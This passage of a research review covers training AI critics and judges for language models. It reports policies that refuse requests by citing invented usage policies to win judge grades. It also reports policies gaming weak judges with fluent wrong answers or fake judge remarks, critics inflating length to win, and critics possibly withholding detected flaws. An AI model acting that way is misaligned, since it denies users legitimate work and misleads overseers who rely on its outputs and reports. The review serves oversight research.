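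In training, the policy receives a task, $x_0$, and writes a first answer, $y_0$. A much larger model criticises it, and the policy writes a second answer, $y_1$, with the task, first answer and critique in view. The obvious objective is to maximise the total reward for both answers:

$$J_{\text{two-turn}} = \mathbb{E}[R(x_0, y_0) + R(x_0, y_1)]$$

But users want the first answer to be good, which is a different objective:

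$$J_{\text{single-turn}} = \mathbb{E}[R(x_0, y_0)]$$

A policy can raise the two-turn total just by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't improve its answers when no critique is given. Song and colleagues therefore added a second source of learning and tested two versions of it.

In self-distillation, the policy learns to give the second answer in response to the original task alone. Each second answer gets a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. Suppose one of four first answers is right and, after criticism, all four second answers are. Each second answer then gets a weight of 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. A second answer that was still wrong would get −0.25, so the policy would learn to avoid it. GRPO normally compares the second answers with one another, which would give all four correct answers an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing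 from them.

Training on the second answer is statistically difficult because the policy wrote it with the critique's help and might never have written it otherwise. The standard correction divides each token's probability without the critique by its probability with it, then multiplies these ratios to get a weight for the answer. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.00004. The weights varied so much that training became unstable, so the team dropped the correction and accepted some bias.

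In feedback modelling, the policy learns to predict the critique word by word, in addition to ordinary reinforcement learning. This gives it detailed information even about tasks on which every attempt fails. The policy can also later criticise its own answers. Several rounds of self-criticism improved its results further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

The table shows how an eight-billion-parameter policy performed on its first answer, with no critique. The first three tasks are logic and planning puzzles, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems. A model graded the stories out of 10.

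| Task | Before training | Reward only, one turn | Reward only, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

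Two-turn training alone usually didn't improve the first answer, though Binary Matrix was a striking exception. The new methods helped a lot on the puzzles and modestly on mathematics. The content of the critiques also mattered, since self-distillation did worse when the team replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct.

The critic had 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the policy, so some of the gain probably came from the critic's greater knowledge. Critiques from a model no better than the policy might teach it less. With self-distillation, a false critique that leads to a wrong answer produces an example to avoid, but feedback modelling trains the policy to reproduce the critique even if the error it describes doesn't exist.

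### A critic that keeps up with the policy

All of these routes change the policy, and the changed policy makes different mistakes. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that shop online, do household tasks in a text-based simulation, run simulated science experiments and answer questions by searching. They had another model diagnose each failure at early, middle and late stages of training. The most common types changed between stages, although some persisted in the household and science tasks.

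Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the policy together. The policy attempts a task and gets a score between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques, and the policy makes a new attempt for each. GRPO then updates the policy according to the new scores and the critic according to

$$r_{\text{critic}} = \ln\left(\frac{1.1 - s_{\text{old}}}{1.1 - s_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

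The old score cancels out when GRPO compares critiques of the same attempt, as it does with *ProCrit*'s reward. The logarithm gives more reward for improvements near a perfect score. A critique that leads to a score of 0.95 gets 0.29 more reward than one that leads to 0.90, while one that leads to 0.15 gets only 0.05 more than one that leads to 0.10. This trains the critic to keep finding small faults in attempts that are nearly right. Replacing the logarithm with the plain difference in scores lowered the final shopping result from 90.0 to 86.7.

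As training went on, the critiques became more specific. In the shopping task, the share that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13% to 42%. To see whether the critic needed to change, the team repeated the training with its weights frozen. These are the results for a four-billion-parameter policy:

| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
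|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

The policy did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic on two of the four tasks. A seven-billion-parameter policy also did worse with a frozen critic on the science task, but not on the household task. Training both models took 11–25% longer than training a policy without a critic.

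The test does not isolate the effect of an outdated critic, because the frozen critic was apparently never trained for these tasks. Freezing a trained critic halfway through would have been more informative. The shopping results do fit the team's explanation, since the policy with the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in mathematics. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), frozen critics did no better than no critic, but a critic trained alongside the policy helped.

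### How a policy learns to please its critic

A policy can learn to mislead a critic, just as it can learn to mislead raters, because the errors they miss don't lower its reward.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this on school-level mathematics problems with known answers. The judges were frozen models that read a solution and assessed whether its final answer was correct, without writing a critique. The table shows the results of training a policy with half a billion parameters against three of these judges for 150 steps.

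| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The policy learned to write fluent wrong solutions. A larger policy, trained against the strongest of these judges, worked through a word problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. Rewarding the small policy for truly correct answers didn't detectably improve its accuracy either, so the judges don't explain its lack of progress. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with that reward, so training against a weak judge did cause the collapse to 2%.

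In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used general user requests to test whether a judge that reasons in words before scoring is harder to fool. They trained small judges to imitate a large model's scores, trained policies against the small judges, and had the large model grade the results. Policies trained against judges that gave only a score soon earned higher rewards from those judges but lower grades from the large model. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first earned high grades from both their judges and the large model.

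The policies earned high grades by refusing the request, citing a usage policy they had invented to fit it, and adding an assessment that declared the refusal appropriate. The large model gave these answers high grades even though its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. So did GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard. An eight-billion-parameter policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the benchmark's creative-writing requests. Reasoning made the judges agree more with the large model, but it also led them to reward the same refusals. High grades from another model are therefore weak evidence that a critic has improved a policy. Results checked by a program, like those on IFEval, are more convincing.

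### One checker for training, another for people

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that OpenAI should use one critic to train its coding models and another to review code for people. The training critic should catch as many mistakes as possible, and its false alarms matter less because nobody has to read them. It can also use extra information about the task, so it doesn't have to guess what the programmer wanted.

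A reviewer that comments on people's code often does have to guess, and every comment takes up somebody's time. The team wants comments for which this quantity is as high as possible:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. A comment with a 40% chance of being right saves an average of 24 − 10 − 9 = 5 minutes. At 25%, the result is 15 − 10 − 11.25, a loss of about 6 minutes. A training checker might usefully report both problems, but the reviewer should report only the one with a 40% chance of being real.

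The team also worries that a policy trained too hard against an oversensitive checker might learn to satisfy it by writing overly cautious or stylised code that annoys users. The post reports no experiment on this risk, but the reasoning is sound. Random false alarms mostly add noise to the reward, whereas a checker that always flags an unfamiliar but correct technique trains the policy to avoid that technique. How many false alarms are acceptable in training should therefore depend on whether they follow a pattern.

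### The comparison that is missing for human raters

Critics at OpenAI began as a way to improve human ratings and, through them, the policy. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. measured critiques and raters' judgments, but neither group compared a policy trained on ratings made with a critic's help to one trained on ratings made without it. Better ratings should improve the policy, but how much depends on the reward model and on how hard the policy is trained against it.

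Kenton and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a model in place of the raters. They trained a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. Its votes were the only measure of correctness used in training, and the researchers used the true answers just to evaluate the results. In one version, the judge saw the solution alone. In the other, it also saw a critique by a second copy of the policy, which received more reward when more votes went against the solution.

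Without a critic, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The policy had learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy arguably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from other differences in the training setup. The version with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on improving solutions, which would also make the policy slower to discover tricks.

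The critic also learned to exploit its reward. In preliminary runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The team had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic quibbled about the wording of problems. It did so whether it was told to confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution, because the reward was the same in both cases.

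## Must the critic be a separate and equally capable model?

Kenton and colleagues trained a second copy of the policy as the critic. A copy is convenient because the developer maintains only one model, and the critic has all of the policy's abilities. But if the policy's error came from a misunderstanding, the copy may share it. A model from another family might notice the error, but only if it is strong enough to follow the work.

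### Can a model correct its own answers?

Evidence from 2023 suggested that models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside information, such as test results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again without such information. Earlier studies had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. This meant that models revised only wrong answers and could never change a right answer to a wrong one.

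The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
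| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The models couldn't reliably tell their right answers from their wrong ones, so they often abandoned right ones when asked to look for problems. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report serious problems, but only to 58% when asked to verify the answer and explain. One earlier success, on a writing task, came from a first prompt that left out instructions the model received only at the review stage. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after correcting itself.

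Newer models do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after revision for three of the five. SAT problems are logical formulas like the 3-SAT example given earlier, BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions.

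| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BBEH, open-ended | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The biggest gains came on SAT, where a model can check a proposed answer clause by clause. Gemini Pro, the strongest of the five models, gained little outside SAT. On HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers and changed 9.3% from right to wrong. (The other rows are for Gemini 3 Pro.) The study didn't compare revision with using the same compute for more attempts. Huang and colleagues had made such a comparison in 2023 with copies of ChatGPT that criticised one another. With nine responses per problem, the copies reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over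 nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

The earlier formula for k and f implies that revision can lower a strong model's accuracy, because there are few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to break. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates in open models. One reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, started at 79.5% on GSM8K. It fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and broke 4.2% of its right ones, a gain of 6.5 points. With the same rates, a model that started at 92% would gain nothing, and one that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points. Another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, started at 92.5%. It fixed 27 answers and broke 31, although a length limit had cut short about half of its original reasoning.

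Across 29 open models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading-comprehension test, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. So the 2023 paper's title is now too strong, but asking a model to "check your answer" may still lower its accuracy instead of raising it.

Reasoning models may also gain less from a separate review because they already check their work as they write. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

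### Does it matter whose answer it is?

A model that leaves an error in its own answer may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two causes by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the end of the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues.

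The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in a model's success rate when an error appears as its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error but 28% of the time when the error appears as its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Most of this failure was easy to remove. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples, many of which contained corrections, shrank it by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Their training data contains many examples of a mistake followed by a correction, which are rare in ordinary fine-tuning data.

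These errors had been inserted, however. When Tsui took errors that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may miss the rest no matter whose work they appear in. Giving an answer to a fresh copy of the same model therefore takes little effort and helps slightly, but the copy has the same gaps in its knowledge.

Training can teach a model to judge its own work more strictly. DeepSeek's proof generator at first overlooked flaws that a dedicated verifier easily found. After Shao and colleagues rewarded it for assessing its own proofs honestly, it wrote 32 proofs for each problem and chose one using its own scores. The chosen proofs got much higher grades than the average proof, though the team's verifier assigned those grades. In the large searches on contest problems, the generator both wrote and checked all the proofs.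 DeepSeek thus needed a separate verifier to train the generator, but not to use it.

### Can a critic describe every flaw it detects?

The critic from the 2022 study did not report every flaw it could detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by comparing three abilities of the same model on its own summaries.

| Ability | How the team chose a summary |
|---|---|
| Generator (G) | Take one summary as it comes |
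| Discriminator (D) | Write two and keep the one that the model scores as less likely to be flawed |
| Critic (C) | Write two, have the model critique each, and keep the one with the less severe valid criticism |

People decided whether each critique was valid and how severe the problem was. They also judged the quality of the summaries each method chose.

Suppose raters compare each chosen summary with one drawn at random from the same pair, and a draw counts as half a win. Choosing blindly scores 50%. Always choosing the better summary scores 75%, because half the time the random draw is the same summary and the other half it is the worse one. If the discriminator scores 62% and the critic 58%, there are three gaps:

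- **Generator–discriminator, 12 points:** how well the model can tell when its own answers are poor.
- **Generator–critic, 8 points:** how much its critiques help someone choose between its answers.
- **Critic–discriminator, 4 points:** how much better it is at detecting flaws than at explaining them.

In the actual results, the first two gaps were positive except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The critic–discriminator gap on summaries was positive and did not close as models got larger. On most of the artificial tasks, this gap may have narrowed as models got larger, but the trends were inconsistent.

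This gap matters for trust because if a critic detects a flaw but doesn't describe it, a reviewer relying on its critiques may think the answer is sound. The reviewer also can't tell whether the critic was unable to explain the flaw or had learned not to mention it. Saunders and colleagues argue that training models to always point out the flaws they notice would do much to make them trustworthy. Until then, a developer could send an answer to an expert when its flaw score is high but the critic has given no valid criticism.

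A gap can have causes other than concealment, though, because the discriminator can use clues that no reviewer would accept as a criticism. In this study, it might have recognised a rater's writing style and learned that their summaries tended to be poor. The measure also favours the critic in one respect, since the critic can guess at a flaw and leave a person to reject it if it is wrong. This could make the gap look smaller than it is.

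The closest recent equivalent is the difference in Kong and colleagues' test between how often GPT-5.5 rejected invalid proofs and how often it gave the right reasons. It shows that a strong model in 2026 can still reject flawed work without being able to say what is wrong with it. The difference doesn't measure how much the model knew but didn't say, because it includes rejections that were right by luck.

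### Does criticism keep pace as models grow?

As a policy improves, its remaining errors become harder to find. In the 2022 study, raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of summaries from the weakest models, but in over 30% of those from the best. Even among summaries with known flaws, those from larger models were harder for a given critic to criticise.

Larger models were nevertheless better at criticising their own summaries, because their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of criticising those summaries. The pattern was less clear on Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks, and they did not know whether it would hold if reinforcement learning trained both the writer and the critic.

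*Variation in Verification* (2025) explains why stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy for a checker to spot. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound and the checker accepts it. This pattern held in three subject areas and for nearly all the checkers tested.

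*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and the share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But a model that approved every step would have equal shares, so the result shows only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

To measure how much reasoning a code reviewer needs, Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex different limits on its reasoning and counted how many known problems it found in OpenAI's own code. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the coding model had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More reasoning mainly reduced false alarms.

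But recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people at every thinking budget, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the team cut the budget. The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so it may miss the kinds of errors it makes. The bugs left in Codex's code may also be subtler. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no reviewer from another model family and compared different pieces of code.

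The true recall is probably lower as well, because the test included only problems that an earlier reviewing model had reported and a person had confirmed. Any error that OpenAI's models always miss would be absent from it. The team also watches for signs that the coding model is learning to evade its reviewer, but says it has no clean way to measure this directly.

### How similar are different models' errors?

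A critic from another company helps most if its errors are unrelated to the policy's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company overlapped more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

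Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, the average probability that the two models choose the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the expected agreement, which two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated.

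Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Unrelated models would agree on the right option 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. They would agree on the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

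Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. If this continues, using a critic from another developer will provide less protection just as people come to depend more on AI critics. Models grading other models' answers also gave higher marks to those whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

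Both studies looked at the answers models choose for themselves. A model might still notice a mistake in someone else's reasoning that it would have made itself, so overlap in answers is only indirect evidence that models would miss the same errors when criticizing answers.

Lu and colleagues tested checking directly, using 37 open models from seven families. They defined a checker's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

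Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled what they would have written. Reasoning training made models better at checking other families' answers but also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

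Critics may seem better at checking models from other families partly because a strong model that checks other families is often checking weaker models, which make more errors and more obvious ones. Its checks of other families would then look better even if family made no difference.

### Is a second model worth the cost?

For two current coding models, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 recent competition problems, then reviewed their own and each other's programs without being able to run them. The table gives the share of programs that passed all tests and the average cost per problem.

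| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% ($0.23) | 91.4% ($0.39) | 82.8% ($0.38) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% ($0.19) | 89.7% ($0.44) | 84.5% ($0.31) |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed 21 and broke 6. When it reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's programs produced the largest gain, but this combination cost almost twice as much as Claude working alone and did slightly worse. A developer who can use the stronger model as a reviewer should first consider using it as the writer.

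This experiment puts weak reviewers at a disadvantage because the reviewer wrote the final program, with no explanation, and the writer couldn't reject bad advice. When a critic only gives advice, a weaker one can help, as CTRL's critic did for GPT-4o on hard competition problems. A critic therefore doesn't have to be as capable as the policy, but it is riskier when it decides the final answer.

The case for using a different model is strongest when it serves as a second reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the material. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company together found 56.7%.

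Ability may explain this result too, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than the writer's own model. Song also had no raw output for the same-model reviews and excluded one run of doubtful origin. The errors were planted, so they may not be the kind that Claude would make and then overlook, which an outside critic is supposed to catch.

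A developer who trains a separate critic needs extra compute and also has to keep the critic up to date as the policy's mistakes change. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the policy sometimes did worse with a frozen critic than with no critic. A single model that generates and critiques outputs avoids this problem, and its two skills can improve together. Shao and colleagues started each new proof generator from the latest verifier, then started the next verifier from a model that combined both skills.

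For routine work, a fresh copy of the best available model, trained to criticise, is a reasonable default. When a missed error would be expensive, a second model of similar strength from another company is worth paying for. Before relying on the second model, the developer should measure how many of the errors the policy makes on its own are found by that model but missed by the copy, because models from different companies can miss the same errors.

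## Do people find more errors with a critic's help?

A critic can find many errors without helping the person who reads its comments. That person may reject the true comments, accept the false ones or stop looking for other errors. To measure the benefit, experiments have to compare people who review with and without a critic. OpenAI ran two such experiments with the critics it trained in 2022 and 2024. Later experiments prompted general-purpose models to act as critics, and their results are more mixed.

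### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues gave raters a passage, a question about it and a summary, and asked them to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could. The passages were longer than those the critic had trained on, because the team expected the critic to help more with longer passages. Each summary was written by the model, by a rater doing an honest job, or by that same rater trying to mislead readers with a flaw that was hard to spot. Raters worked either alone or with the critic, which made six conditions for each passage, and a different rater who had never seen the passage took each one.

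Raters in the assisted conditions saw up to eight critiques, with duplicates removed, sorted by the model's helpfulness score. They could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and edit it there. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

With the critic, raters reported about 50% more problems. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and many were about omissions, but raters also reported more major and critical flaws. They took only slightly longer. They copied about as many critiques from the critic as unaided raters found in total, so they must have written only about half as many themselves as unaided raters did.

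A longer list doesn't prove that raters noticed more real flaws. They might have copied the model's critiques without checking them, and summaries have no answer key that would reveal the mistakes. The misleading summaries avoid this problem because their writers had recorded the flaw in each one. The writers then checked whether other raters had found the planted flaw, and judged whether each of the raters' other criticisms was valid.

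| Misleading summaries | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |

The planted flaws show that the extra criticisms included real problems, but not that raters were checking the critic's suggestions. A rater who copied every suggestion would also report the planted flaw whenever the critic mentioned it. However, the critic's comments were helpful much less often than people's own, so copying them all would have lowered the share of valid criticisms. That share hardly dropped, so raters must have been rejecting many of the bad suggestions.

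The margins are one standard error, so the 18-point gain is about 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence for a single experiment but not overwhelming. The number of invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary on these figures, simply because the lists were longer.

The task was also fairly easy, taking people ten minutes at most, and the critic was trained on critiques from the same pool of raters. Its suggestions may therefore have helped in the same way a colleague's notes would. No raters in the experiment saw a colleague's notes, so the results don't show whether a second person would have helped just as much.

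### CriticGPT, people and teams

McAleese and colleagues set a harder task, in which raters from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote critiques of programs. The raters reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. In the assisted version, the form already contained CriticGPT's critique, and raters could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Different raters then compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them.

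The study made three comparisons that are easy to confuse. The table shows the results for natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers.

| Comparison | Overall preference | Coverage of serious problems | False or trivial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone against people alone | CriticGPT, 62.8% | CriticGPT better | CriticGPT made many more |
| People with CriticGPT against people alone | With CriticGPT, 60.4% | With CriticGPT better | With CriticGPT more |
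| People with CriticGPT against CriticGPT alone | – | No improvement | With CriticGPT fewer |

CriticGPT's advantage over people was larger on inserted bugs, the kind it was trained on. Raters preferred model-written critiques of these bugs to human ones over 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute people's weaker results mainly to their shorter reviews, followed by their unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries and then the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. The result therefore applies to the reviewers OpenAI was paying, not to the best programmers available.

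Only the comparison between people with and without CriticGPT measures how much the critic helps. The 60.4% preference is more than four standard errors above an even split, and the assisted critiques were substantially more complete. This is strong evidence that the critic improved these raters' critiques.

It is much less clear what the people added to the critic. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments or left them unchanged, and less often edited them or wrote new ones. They acted mainly as a filter, which would explain why the teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's but contained fewer false claims. The teams achieved a better balance between missed problems and false claims than CriticGPT alone did at any critique length the researchers tried. But the study gives no reason to add a person if the only aim is to catch as many bugs as possible.

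### Choosing the correct program

A good critique is only useful for training if it leads to a better grade. McAleese and colleagues report a more direct test of whether critiques improve grading in an appendix. They collected pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, with one program in each pair that passed all the tests and one that failed. Raters had 20 minutes to decide which was correct and couldn't run the code. Some of them saw a critique of each program.

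The critiques made no significant difference. The team suspects that the critic had too little computing time. ChatGPT rarely solved problems this hard, so the researchers had to generate many programs to get a correct one, but the critic had only one attempt at finding what was wrong with the incorrect one. The researchers also used an early critic without the search procedure, so the final CriticGPT might have done better.

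Reward models learn from choices between answers, so this experiment is more relevant to RLHF than a comparison of written critiques. It shows that a critic can improve people's reviews of everyday code without helping them on problems at the limit of the model's ability.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also used a critic to audit ChatGPT's training data. They had it critique answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic flagged a problem, another rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

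The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general. If the critic is any good at detecting flaws, the answers it objects to contain more of them, and a second rater would find more in those answers even without reading the critique. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that a critique makes a rater four times as likely to spot a flaw.

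The overall gain from using the critic is unknown because McAleese and colleagues do not give the share of answers in which it claimed a problem. Suppose it claimed a problem in 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Reviewers would find 60 bad answers by checking those 250 with critiques (24%), and the same number by checking all 1,000 without critiques (6%), so the critic would save three-quarters of the work. If it claimed a problem in 500, reviewers would find twice as many bad answers with half the work.

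The audit is therefore good evidence that critics can identify which answers deserve a second look. The team found that selecting answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores turned up more real problems and fewer invented ones. To measure the effect of reading the critique, the team would have needed to give some second raters the same selected answers without the critique. Planting flaws in the answers would also have helped, since a rater who has just read a criticism may lower the rating out of deference.

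### Code review with a prompted model

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who had an average of 11 years' programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 small Java and Python programs. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. They started from scratch, from a review by GPT-4, or from a review that correctly described every planted issue. GPT-4 had no training as a critic and received a one-sentence prompt. The researchers wrote the third kind of review themselves but presented it as automatic, to see how much a perfect critic would help people.

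| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the developer's final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's review led developers to report more issues but no more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6. In one serious bug that GPT-4 missed, a program meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) converted them to base 8.

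Developers given GPT-4's review kept most of its points and commented mainly on the lines it mentioned. Developers who started without a review collectively covered more of the code. Neither supplied review saved a detectable amount of time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the developer has finished a first pass, although they did not test this.

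These results look less favourable than OpenAI's but fit the same pattern. In both studies, people mostly kept or deleted what the model gave them, so the number of errors they reported depended heavily on how many the model had found. People improved with help from CriticGPT, which found more errors than they did, but developers did not improve with help from GPT-4, which found slightly fewer than developers working alone. Developers given the perfect review came close to a perfect result.

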